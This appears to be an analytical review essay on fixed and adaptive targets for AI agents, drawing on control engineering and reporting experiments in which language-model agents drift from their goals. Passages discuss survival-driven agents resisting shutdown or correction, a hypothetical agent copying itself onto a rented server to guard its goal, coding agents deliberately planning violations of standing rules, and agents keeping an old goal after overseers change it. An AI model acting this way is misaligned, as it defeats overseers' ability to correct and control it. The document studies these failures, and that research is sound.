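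A chatbot has no body and no battery to keep charged. For such systems, Christov-Moore and colleagues list substitutes such as a store of energy that every action depletes, a limited budget of computation, or heat that builds up as the system computes. But someone has to decide how fast the store empties and what happens when it runs out. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that experimenters often choose the terminal states of simulations arbitrarily. Operators can also restart a program from a saved copy, so its end is final only if they treat it as final. For most software, designers therefore still set survival-based targets, but indirectly.

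Software has some real limits, such as the memory of the machine it runs on. A system could use these to set useful targets, such as how much memory to keep free, but not to determine how long an answer should be or how many paperclips an office needs.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that pursuing survival can also lead to concern for others. In their view, an agent that aims to survive should increase its empowerment, meaning the influence its actions have over what happens next. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has reason to keep them in good condition. However, empowerment is a quantity to maximise rather than hold at a set-point.

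The evidence for the argument is mixed. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let a "pet" move more. Nothing in the agent's objective mentioned helping, but the researchers had included the pet's states among those the agent represented. Yoshida and Man found helping only when they wrote the partner's needs into the agent's drive. This held even when either agent could be injured and would then need the other to feed it, a mutual dependence that ought to favour the argument. These are three small simulations, so they cannot settle whether the argument holds for more capable agents that plan far ahead.

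Whether a survival-based agent has a stake in continuing depends on how its designer scores shutdown. Under the formula of Pihlakas and Three Laws, an agent two degrees from its target loses 4 points at every step. If scoring stops at shutdown, this agent would gain by being switched off, and an agent exactly on target would neither gain nor lose. Christov-Moore and colleagues' agent would have a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because it loses all its influence in a terminal state.

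They accept that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be more willing to accept correction because they share priorities with people. They offer no experiment to support this. Pihlakas and Three Laws claim as an advantage of homeostatic agents that an agent on target has little reason to stop a person from intervening. A proposal that makes the agent's own survival the target gives up that advantage, because the agent then always has a reason to stop them.

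### Where the explanation stops

Keramati and Gutkin explain an animal's rewards by its set-points, and the set-points are usually explained by evolution. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this explanation is incomplete, because natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They trace the explanation back to thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. They start with a hypothetical chemical system in which reactions build a container and the container keeps the reactions going. Neither part would last without the other, so the whole system can succeed or fail at persisting, a standard that no designer has to set. Hamidi and Deacon concede that they have not shown how such a process could produce anything like evolution in a brain.

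They ask what makes an agent's goals its own, and the regress is a problem for that question. They write that when an engineer supplies the reward function, the agent's normativity is "borrowed, not generated". Adding a drive for curiosity or empowerment does not help, because it replaces one human-designed objective with another. This objection also applies to Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposal, at least where designers build the drive in.

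An engineer choosing a target benefits from taking the standard from the system's users. People in an office want a paperclip machine that works to their standard. If the machine's only standard were its own persistence, there would be no reason for its target to be one paperclip an hour.

Tracing a target value further back does not justify it either. A tendency to store fat may have helped people's ancestors survive famines, but a doctor would not recommend storing fat to a patient with diabetes for that reason. Evolution can explain why the body maintains a certain level without showing that the level is good for the person.

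In artificial systems, the chain of criteria behind a target value is usually short. The paperclip limit of 0.025 depends on the parameter c, which Henry and colleagues adjusted to fit an imagined demand. The thirst penalty of 0.04 comes from a fitness function that Singh, Lewis and Barto wrote. The chain would be endless only if another search had to select each criterion, since every search needs its own criterion. Stopping at a human judgement is harmless in itself, but it causes harm when people cannot see that a judgement was made, for example when they mistake a "gold" score for human opinion or a programmer's limits for the requirements of life.

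It can also be useful for people to choose a criterion for the agent's behaviour and let a search find the number that best meets it. Few people could say whether a thirst penalty should be 0.04 or 0.1, but many could say whether an agent should eat more often. However, a mistake in the criterion is harder to notice. If Singh, Lewis and Barto had counted drinks instead of meals, the search would still have produced a precise thirst penalty, and no one could have detected the error from the number alone.

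## What does a fixed target cost when it is wrong or conditions change?

The simplest policy is to leave the target alone once it is chosen. An auditor can read a fixed target in the code, test the system against it and know that the same number will apply later. If the system does harm, the operator can find out who chose the number. The agent also has no update rule to exploit, so it cannot improve its score by letting the target drift towards its current state.

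Even when the target is fixed, a biased sensor can mislead the system, and a bonus elsewhere in the reward can shift the effective target. If the target moved, an engineer would still have to look for these faults and would also have to check the update rule.

Despite these advantages, a system with a fixed target may keep holding to it after it is no longer the best one. Chemical engineers have worked out how to measure the resulting loss, because a plant that runs at the wrong settings wastes money every hour.

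### Measuring the loss

Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, starts from a cost J that the operators of a plant want to keep low. The best settings depend on disturbances d, such as a change in the raw material. If a controller holds some variable at the set-point c_s regardless, the loss is

L = J(c_s, d) − J_opt(d)

where J_opt(d) is the lowest cost that anyone could achieve under that disturbance. Skogestad calls control "self-optimizing" when constant set-points keep this loss acceptable, so that nobody has to work out new ones after each disturbance. His everyday example is baking. The cookbook gives an oven temperature and a time, and a cook who holds to both usually gets a good cake.

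The loss depends heavily on which variable the controller holds, as a ventilated room shows. Suppose outdoor air contains 420 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide and each person breathes out 0.005 litres of it per second. If a fan brings in Q litres of fresh air per second for n people, the level settles at

CO₂ = 420 + 5,000 × n/Q

In a room ventilated at 100 litres per second, ten people bring carbon dioxide to about 920 ppm. If ten more people come in and the fan speed stays the same, the level climbs to about 1,420 ppm. A controller that holds carbon dioxide at 920 ppm doubles the fan speed instead, with no input about the number of people.

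Suppose that each litre per second of incoming air costs 1 unit, mainly for heating, and that each person suffers 0.02 units of discomfort for every ppm above the outdoor level. The total is then J = Q + 100n²/Q, which is lowest when Q = 10n.

| People | Best fan speed | CO₂ at best speed | Lowest cost | Cost with fan fixed at 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 920 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
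| 10 | 100 | 920 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 920 | 400 | 500 | 100 |

The best fan speed changes with the number of people, but the best carbon dioxide level is always 920 ppm. A designer who fixed the fan speed might conclude that the system needs an adaptive target, when a fixed carbon dioxide target would be enough.

Small errors in the target raise the cost only slightly. With ten people, a target 100 ppm too high adds about 3 units to the cost of 200, one 200 ppm too high adds 11, and one 500 ppm too high adds 50. Near the optimum, the added cost grows roughly with the square of the error. A sensor that reads 100 ppm too low has the same effect as a target 100 ppm too high, so Skogestad counts both kinds of error when he compares variables.

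### Finding a variable whose target can stay fixed

The best carbon dioxide level stays at 920 ppm only because of how the example counts costs. Suppose instead that the main expense is electricity for the fan, which rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and that the price is set so that 100 litres per second is still best for ten people. For twenty people, the best speed is about 141 litres per second, which gives 1,127 ppm. Holding carbon dioxide at 920 ppm now loses about 90 units, while leaving the fan at 100 litres per second loses only 56.

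Even here, a controller can use a fixed target. At the best settings, the indoor carbon dioxide level, measured in ppm above the outdoor level, is always 5 times the fan speed. A controller that holds this ratio at 5 loses nothing, however many people come in. *Self-Optimizing Control*, a survey of the field (Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, 2017), mentions ratios of this kind among the variables that industry has long held constant.

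The survey also gives a condition under which such a variable exists. If there are at least as many independent, noise-free measurements as there are adjustable inputs and disturbances combined, engineers can find combinations of measurements that give zero loss when held constant, at least near the conditions they planned for. The room has one input (the fan speed) and one disturbance (the number of people), so two measurements are enough.

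A variable can have a constant ideal value and still be a bad choice to control. Skogestad gives the example of a mixture of three components, whose fractions always add up to 1. A controller could hold this sum at 1 without affecting anything. He therefore also requires that the controlled variable respond strongly to the system's actions and, because real measurements are noisy, that sensors measure it accurately.

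These requirements can conflict. In a small example of Skogestad's, the best action u always equals the disturbance d, which lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is (u − d)². The best value of 0.1(u − d) is always 0, while the best value of 10u − 5d moves by 5 whenever d moves by 1. If measurement and control can put either variable off by as much as 1, holding 0.1(u − d) at 0 can leave u as far as 10 from its best value, a loss of 100. Holding 10u − 5d at 0 leaves u at most 0.6 away, a loss of at most 0.36.

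A chatbot designer faces a similar choice when setting a target for answer length. One option is a word count, which is easy to measure but has an ideal value that depends on the question. The other is the ratio of the answer's length to the length the question needs. The ideal ratio is always 1, but the needed length is hard to measure.

Jäschke and colleagues also warn against holding a variable at a fixed target if that variable peaks at the best operating point. If the target is slightly above the peak, no setting reaches it, and if it is slightly below, two settings do. For this reason, the evaluation score in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiments would itself have made a poor set-point.

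### When the target has to move

No choice of variable helps if none of the system's measurements reveal the change. Suppose the price of heating the air in the original example doubles, which a carbon dioxide sensor cannot detect. The best carbon dioxide level for ten people rises from 920 to about 1,127 ppm, and a controller that stays at 920 costs 17 units, or 6%, more than necessary.

If the system can read the price from elsewhere, Jäschke and colleagues describe how to use it to shift the set-point. In this example the rule would be

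target = 420 + 500 × √price

where the original price counts as 1. This target is adaptive, but an inspector can check the rule almost as easily as a single number, and nothing the agent does affects the result. The designer could also divide the carbon dioxide above the outdoor level by √price and hold the answer at 500. The target would then be fixed and the fan would behave in exactly the same way. As with the cell chemical that Risvoll and colleagues studied, the same controller fits both descriptions.

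Somebody has to change the target if the system cannot read the price, or if people change their minds about what they want. For example, if patients with lung disease start to use the room, stale air does more harm than before, so the cost J changes. The system can't infer this from measuring the air.

A fixed target can also fail where the calculation behind it doesn't apply. *Plantwide control* notes that the best setting often lies at a limit, such as the greatest load a distillation column can take, and that holding the column there causes no loss. But when conditions change, a different limit can become the important one, and the controller then has to hold a different variable. *Combining Self-Optimizing Control and Extremum-Seeking Control* (2017), a study of an ammonia reactor, notes that the best set-point may shift when a process moves far from the conditions its designers assumed.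 Jäschke and colleagues knew of no systematic way to protect the method against a model with the wrong structure. They also found no general results for processes that never settle into a steady state, a problem Zhou, Wang and colleagues have since taken up in *Dynamic Controlled Variables Based Dynamic Self-Optimizing Control* (2026).

Chemical plants handle these cases in layers. Fast controllers hold the plant at its set-points from second to second, while an engineer or a program recalculates the set-points perhaps once an hour or once a day. Skogestad doubted that plants would ever give both jobs to one central optimiser, because it would depend entirely on an accurate model, which is expensive to build. The set-points need recalculating less often when the controlled variable is well chosen. For an AI system, the equivalent is a target that stays fixed between reviews.

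There are two reasons to be cautious about borrowing this method. First, although plants have long used well-chosen variables, engineers mostly found them by experience. Jäschke and colleagues knew of many simulations of the systematic methods but only one physical experiment. Second, the calculation requires a cost function J. Engineers can derive a plant's J largely from market prices, but the designer of an AI assistant seldom has an agreed cost function, and so can compare targets only by judging their results.

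### Targets that cannot all be met

A system with several fixed targets can fail even when each target is sensible. Suppose an agent has to raise two quantities from 0 to 10 and keep them there. One unit of a shared resource raises either quantity by one, and the agent has 12 units. With equal squared penalties, it does best to give each quantity 6 units, which leaves two gaps of 4 and a total penalty of 32. If the first penalty has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 1, the best split leaves gaps of 1.6 and 6.4.

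This agent has no reason to become idle until it has 20 units. A thirteenth unit would reduce the equal-weight penalty from 32 to 24.5, and further units up to 20 would reduce it more. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas describes an agent that becomes idle once it has met its targets, but this applies only if the agent can meet them all together. Bounded targets do limit the resources an agent seeks, but the limit is the total its targets require, which can be far more than anyone meant it to have.

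One badly wrong target can use up almost all of an agent's resources. Suppose someone mistakenly sets the target for the first of two quantities at 100, and each unit of the resource raises that quantity by only 0.1. With equal squared penalties, the agent does best to spend 11.88 of its 12 units on the first quantity, which reaches about 1.2. The second quantity gets 0.12 units instead of the 10 it needs. The agent would also keep seeking more of the resource until it had 1,010 units. If the first target had been 10, the agent would have spent about 3 units on the first quantity and 9 on the second.

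Pihlakas foresees this problem. He calls an objective that the agent cannot achieve without sacrificing everything else "sort of a negative utility monster", because it always stays further from its target than the other objectives do. He concludes that the agent sometimes has to abandon an objective. He also notes that some choices are all-or-nothing, so the agent cannot compromise by doing half of each.

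He does not say how the agent should decide what to abandon. A designer could cap the penalty, so that a gap of more than 20, say, counts no more than a gap of 20. In the example with the mistaken target, the agent would then gain nothing by spending units on the first quantity. It would spend 10 units on the second, meet that target exactly and have 2 units left over. But a cap also makes the agent give up in an emergency, when a gap is large and people may most want it to keep trying. The agent could instead report that its targets conflict and let a person decide, but this works only when there is time to wait for an answer.

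### The search for certainty

An agent that can reach all its targets may still act to make success more certain. A reader raised this objection in a comment under Pihlakas's post, with the example of an AI system that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty would be too much work for the system. But it could rent a server, copy its program without the part that makes effort unpleasant, and leave the copy to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Giving the system other objectives would not obviously help, since it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

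*Can we just make it lazy?*, an online companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about satisficing AI systems. According to the page, they "aren't a stable equilibrium" because such a system would not mind building a harder-working one or removing its own laziness.

The squared penalty makes the objection more serious. If a thief took all 100 paperclips, the penalty would be 100², or 10,000. Cutting the probability of theft from 0.01% to 0.0001% therefore lowers the expected penalty by 0.99, almost as much as making up a real shortage of one paperclip would. The penalty for a large failure has no upper limit, so the agent has reason to guard heavily against rare disasters.

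Pihlakas agreed that the scenario was plausible, but said that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent, not sufficient. He disputed that the copy would have no downside for the agent, because the agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He said a properly built copy would also have diminishing returns and would respect the original agent's other objectives. He added that an order for 100 paperclips does not usually mean 100 must be in the bin forever, since somebody will probably collect them.

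The argument from responsibility works only if responsibility carries a penalty in the agent's objective. A court could hold the operator liable without changing the agent's calculation. Suppose the designer adds a target of zero unsupervised copies, with a squared penalty and a weight of 1. Launching one copy then adds a penalty of 1, slightly more than the 0.99 the agent gains. But with 200 paperclips in the bin, the gain would be almost 4, so the agent would launch the copy. The requirement that the copy be properly built has a similar weakness, because the agent would choose the copy's design by its own objective rather than its designer's.

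Pihlakas's point about collection is more useful. An agent scored only on the number of paperclips at the moment of delivery gains nothing by guarding them afterwards, though it could still go to great lengths to be certain of the delivery itself. This remedy also can't be applied to a room's temperature or a patient's blood sugar, which a system has to maintain for as long as it runs.

The objection also has weak points, because it assumes that the agent can build a stronger version of itself and that this version's work would not disturb anything the agent cares about. If the fortress used steel that another of the agent's objectives required, the agent would have to count that loss. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same companion site, predicts that training would not produce restraint that survives in a superintelligent system. Its reason is that pushing hard towards a goal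 is a simpler pattern than pushing a little and never building anything that pushes harder. This is a forecast, and Pihlakas's reply is an argument about how agents ought to be built, so an experiment could still change how convincing each one is.

An adaptive target would have the same problem, because an agent could seek certainty about a moving target just as well. The designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. The agent would then gain nothing from extra certainty, so it would have no positive reason to build the copy. But it would also have no reason to avoid building it if that were an easy way to reach 99%. A rule to prefer the plan with the least effort would help only if it counted the copy's effort as the agent's own.

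### Points and ranges

Accepting 99% replaces a single point with a range, and designers can do the same for the controlled variable. Pihlakas's post allows each objective either a range or a set-point, though its formula uses only set-points. In a noisy world, an agent with a point target is almost never exactly on it, so the agent nearly always has some penalty left to remove. If random disturbances follow a bell curve and typically push a quantity about 1 unit off target, the quantity would fall outside a range of 3 units on either side only about 0.3% of the time. The agent would still have a reason to prevent those cases, but a much weaker one.

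Ranges can also resolve conflicts between targets. The agent with 12 units, which could not meet two targets of 10, can satisfy two ranges of 6 to 10 and has no use for a thirteenth unit. If the ranges run from 8 to 12, it still falls short, but it would stop seeking resources at 16 units instead of 20.

A range also lets an agent time its actions sensibly. Pihlakas points out that an agent which tried to keep hunger and thirst perfectly balanced at every moment would run back and forth between food and water, spending most of its time travelling and getting less of both. If each need has a range, the agent can finish a meal before it goes to drink.

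An operator can choose the width of the target range by deciding how much loss to accept. In the original ventilation example with ten people, if the operator accepts a cost up to 2.5% above the minimum, the fan can run at anything from 80 to 125 litres per second, which keeps CO2 between 820 and 1,045 ppm. The range extends further above 920 ppm than below it because the cost of extra fresh air rises faster than the discomfort of stale air. If the cost rises more steeply away from its minimum, the same tolerance gives a narrower range, and a point target may be better.

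An agent given a target range may settle at one end of it. If it also has a reason to save energy, it will let the air drift up to 1,045 ppm and keep it there, so the upper limit becomes its effective set-point. The designer should therefore choose limits at which the system could acceptably stay all the time.

This drift can be useful when conditions change. If heating becomes twice as expensive, the best level is 1,127 ppm, which is outside the range, but an energy-saving agent at 1,045 ppm loses only about 2 units, compared with 17 for a controller that holds 920 ppm. The range alone would not produce this improvement, because an agent with no reason to save energy could just as well settle at 820 ppm, where the higher price would increase its loss.

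## Do language-model agents hold the targets they are given?

A controller with a fixed target compares every measurement with that target. A language-model agent, in which a language model chooses each action, usually has no such comparison built in. Its target is a sentence in its instructions, and at each step the model generates the next action from those instructions and a growing record of its earlier actions. The agent can therefore stop following the target during a run even though the target itself hasn't changed.

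### Four tasks in plain numbers

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can follow homeostatic objectives. They reduced each task to a few numbers. At every step the model read the current amounts and its latest reward as text, then answered with how much to add or harvest. Where a quantity had a target, the reward fell when the amount was above or below it, so the model got a signal whenever it overshot. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, each did ten trials of 100 steps on every task.

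Keeping a single quantity near its target was generally easy for both, even though random changes kept pushing the quantity up and down.

The models did less well at harvesting a renewable food supply. One let the supply grow to its maximum and then took less than it could have, often cycling needlessly through slightly different amounts. The other took too much, which slowed the regrowth, but never used up the supply.

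In another task, each model divided 10 units a step between two totals that had no upper target. Each added unit brought a smaller reward as its total grew, so keeping the totals balanced earned more. Both models frequently put everything into one. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1, and from step 11 to the end it gave all 10 to the same total. That total reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still went from 5–5 to 0–10 within six steps and stayed there.

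The remaining task had two quantities, each with its own target. They were independent, so the model only had to do the easy task twice. Both models often managed this for a while and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one GPT-4o mini trial, quantity B was already 287 above target at step 28. From step 31, the model kept raising the amount it added:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
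|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 43 | 5 | 0 | +5 | +794 |
| 98 | 0 | 320 | 0 | +10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

Lack of memory doesn't explain this, because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was still far from full. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses had no clear link to how full the window was.

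*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (2025) prints excerpts from failed trials but gives no total scores. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging over trials hides the failures, which begin at different steps and can affect either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but one could still count the failed trials, since some trials went well to the end and those that went wrong usually did not recover. With ten trials per model, the count would be a rough measure, because 3 failures in 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

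The abstract of a 2026 revision of *BioBlue* describes the same failures but names no newer models and gives no failure rates. The published traces show that two small models from 2024 could fail in this way, but they don't establish how often that happened or whether current models do the same, so they are best treated as historical evidence.

### Copying, maximising or losing count

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. One is self-imitation, in which the model increasingly repeats the pattern of its recent actions instead of following its instructions. Another is that reinforcement learning usually rewards getting more, so a model falls back on maximising when a situation confuses it. They also suggest that long repetitive runs may shift the model's internal state, and compare this with stress or boredom in people.

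Their explanation for why models neglect one quantity is that training may simply add up different rewards. Under addition, splitting 10 units 5–5 gives the same total reward as splitting them 10–0. If the reward for each share is instead the square root of its size, the 5–5 split gives about 4.5 and the 10–0 split about 3.2. They note that a 2022 Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant weighted the two qualities linearly. Adding rewards could explain why a model ignores a quantity, but not why it pushes a quantity past a target when each extra unit lowers the reward.

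The printed traces fit copying better than maximising. A maximiser would have no reason to add 15 units when it could add 325, yet GPT-4o mini raised the amount in steps of 5. In another trial it began adding 3 or 4 units to B at around step 42, was still adding 3 at the end, and finished 227 above target. The splits of 5–5, 6–4 and 7–3 also look like a model continuing a number series. However, single-target runs leave equally repetitive records, and most of those runs went well. The revised abstract of *BioBlue* lists this as an open question.

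The other possible explanation is limited ability, since a small model might lose track of two numbers over 100 steps. The traces are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. In the trial that ended 227 above target, the model's last two answers gave A 5 and 6 units when A was 6 and 3 below its target, which was roughly right. Both answers also gave B 3 units, although B was more than 200 above its target. The model could still respond to a gap, but it did so for only one of the two quantities.

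The direction of the errors is weaker evidence of a bias towards maximising than it seems. None of the printed actions removes units, and if the models could only add them, careless control would tend to overshoot even without such a bias.

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing what the model reads. Halfway through a failed run, the researcher could give the model only the instructions and the current readings. If it then gave B nothing, this would show that it can control B and that the record of past actions probably caused the failure. The researcher could also replace the record with one of good control. A model that copies its past actions should keep controlling well, while one that tends to maximise should eventually start maximising again.

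### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received emails and news items that favoured another goal, such as cutting emissions, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that served its instructed goal, compared with a run without this pressure. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

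When the goal was simply stated, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

Drift returned when the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first and then recognise when to go back to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks even after 64 steps, though in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few of the wrong ones.

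To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance between the instructions and the current step was not the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies in the record. They see this as only suggestive evidence of pattern-matching, which is close to self-imitation, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copied random strings could not trade at all, so it would get the maximum drift score without having adopted a different goal.

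In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for copying, using newer models. They repeated the fund experiment with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted. The instructions and pressure were unchanged, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

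The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent sorted a queue of patients, nearly all the models recovered after taking over. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choice of actions may be the reason.

These experiments make an agent choose between two goals. None requires it to keep a quantity near a target value, so they don't show whether newer models would pass the two-target task in *BioBlue*.

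### A changed target or a failure to pursue it

An agent that acts against its stated target may be pursuing a different target or failing to pursue the stated one. By Gordon's test, a target has moved only if the system defends the new level, as a body does in a fever. In the trace above, GPT-4o mini did not defend any level of B. It added 315, 320 and 325 units in successive steps, while random changes moved B by 0, −5 and +2. It had stopped regulating B rather than adopted a new set-point for it. A stayed within 10 units of its target in every step that the paper prints.

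A drift score may not distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal but leaves earlier investments in place. Menon and colleagues score an agent by the share of the fund in the wrong stocks. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini first pursued low emissions as a temporary goal and kept doing so for ten steps after it should have switched to profit. When newer models took over, most of them named the right goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. Suppose 80 of the fund's 100 units are still in old stocks and the new agent has invested the other 20 correctly. Its score is 0.8, although all its purchases served the stated goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. In a related experiment without that instruction, GPT-5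 mini struggled to follow the goal consistently, though it otherwise did so. Some apparent drift may therefore come from an unclear target.

Asking an agent to state its goal is another way to check whether it has kept its target. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of the hardest runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of its runs. These results match the two models' drift scores. But the agent can see its whole record when it answers, so it may infer a goal from what it has just done. Its answer doesn't prove that it had that goal when it acted.

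In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row and a standing rule to follow throughout. One rule favoured speed and told the agent to rely on a stored login check instead of repeating it, while comments in the code urged the agent to put security first. Under this rule, GPT-5 mini was committing violations in every run by the ninth task, and a second language model that read the logs judged that the agent had explicitly planned every violation. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift. A preference from training seems to shift the effective target here, as the bonus for tasty food does in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

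Other violations looked like mistakes. One rule required agents to write passwords directly into test code, and GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often as a run went on, even without comments against it. The second model found no plan behind these cases, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents simply failed to follow the rule. They caution that that model's judgments were less reliable than a plain text search for violations.

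*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes abandoning a goal from losing track of which object the goal refers to. The agent played puzzle games while ordinary code stored its plan. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the agent's rate of abandonment rose from 0 to 1, but it never acted on the wrong object. This is weak evidence that agents forget their goals, because without the stored plan, Arjmandi scored the agent against a plan it had never seen. Only two of the three runs without the stored plan produced a score, and no agent completed a level in 52 runs.

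An agent can also keep pursuing its old target after a person changes it. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agent's instructions from profit to low emissions and left the agent's record unchanged. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though Sonnet's reasoning version usually switched. Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can appear faithful to a goal just by repeating its first responses. A long period of good control is therefore poor evidence of what such an agent will do when someone changes the target in its instructions.

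## What does an agent gain by adjusting its own targets?

The language-model agents that stopped following their targets did so by accident. Other researchers, drawing on the biology of allostasis, deliberately build agents whose targets change with conditions, and expect them to cope better with a changing world. But an agent with a fixed target can also adapt considerably by changing what it does and when, so adjusting the target is useful only if it adds to what such an agent can already do.

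### Acting early while the target stays put

The simulated animal that learned to shiver at a bell kept the same temperature target throughout. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, worked out how much such an animal should shiver. Suppose the coming cold will lower its temperature by l degrees, and it can first warm itself by k degrees. It is then k degrees too warm for one step and l − k degrees too cold for the next, after which its temperature returns to normal. If the drive is the squared distance from the target, the discounted deviation is

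k² + γ(l − k)²

The discounted deviation is lowest when the animal warms itself by k = γl/(1 + γ), which is about half the expected drop l when the discount factor γ is close to 1. For a drop of 2 degrees and γ = 0.9, the animal should warm itself by about 0.95 degrees, which cuts the discounted deviation from 3.6 to 1.9.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that early shivering has no advantage without discounting, just as a detour then carries no penalty. The advantage also depends on the shape of the drive. If the drive is the plain distance, the sum becomes k + γ(l − k), and the animal does best not to shiver early.

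Keramati and Gutkin's later model reproduced an experiment on rats. Ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature, and the experimenters gave a cue before each daily injection. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response with a fixed set-point, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the rats' set-point had moved up. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming, whereas they read theories of allostasis as treating such early responses as reflexes.

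Yoshida and colleagues extend this reasoning to fever, the clearest biological case of a changed target. An agent that regulates both its temperature and its immune state may let its temperature rise for a while if the heat helps clear an infection and so reduces total deviation over time. If someone cooled this agent during the infection, it would have reason to warm itself again. By Gordon's test, its set-point would seem to have moved, although both targets had stayed the same.

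All these agents have to learn what a cue predicts or how one variable affects another. A moving target is therefore most interesting for agents that cannot learn this or that get no cue.

### A target that falls under stress

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, built agents of this kind. Each has two needs, energy and company, which it measures on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not learn. At each step it compares the strength of two urges, to eat and to touch another agent, and follows the stronger one:

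urge = (target − present level) × (1 + availability)

Availability is how much food or company the agent perceives. A meal adds 0.25 to its energy.

A stress signal C, modelled on the hormone cortisol, moves the energy target. C rises when the agent is far from its targets and falls when it can see food or a favourable partner. If its two gaps average 0.2 and nothing useful is in sight, C rises by 0.001 a step. The energy target I then follows this update rule:

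dI/dt = −k dC/dt + g(I_base − I)

The first term lowers the target when stress rises and raises it when stress falls. The second pulls the target back towards a baseline. Khan sets k to 2, g to 0.001 and the baseline to 0.7, and keeps the target between 0.5 and 1.0.

With these values, a quick rise of 0.1 in C lowers the target from 0.7 to 0.5, its lower limit. If C then stays at its new level, the pull towards the baseline halves the gap in about 690 steps. After 2,000 steps the target is back at about 0.67, even if food is still just as scarce. The rule responds to changes in stress, so a lasting shortage gradually stops affecting the target.

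If the program cuts the target off at its limits, a shortage can leave the target higher than it was before. Suppose C rises quickly by 0.3 and then falls back by 0.3. The first 0.1 of the rise lowers the target to 0.5, its lower limit, so the rest of the rise has no effect. Every fall of 0.1 then adds 0.2 to the target, which ends at 1.0 although C is back where it started. The agent will then eat more than it did before the shortage. This could help it build up a reserve, but the increase comes from the limits and not from any forecast of the next shortage.

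Khan describes this kind of regulation as anticipatory, and under the equations the agent does get some warning, because food can disappear from view before the agent's energy falls. Otherwise the rule reacts to what has already happened. The fixed-target agent that shivers at a bell looks further ahead.

### How long the agents lived

Khan compared three kinds of regulation in three worlds. Some agents kept a fixed energy target of 0.7, some used the update rule, and some used the rule with a social signal. The first world always had four pieces of food. In the second, the number fell from four to one and climbed back, changing by one every 2,000 steps. In the third, it switched between four and one every 2,000 steps. Each run lasted 30,000 steps and had six agents of the same kind living together. There were 24 runs for each of the nine combinations of regulation and world.

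| Comparison | Average gain in length of life | Reported range |
|---|---|---|
| Moving target against fixed target | 13% | 0.3–26% |
| Moving target and social signal against fixed target | 29% | 18–40% |
| Moving target and social signal against moving target alone | 19% | 7–31% |

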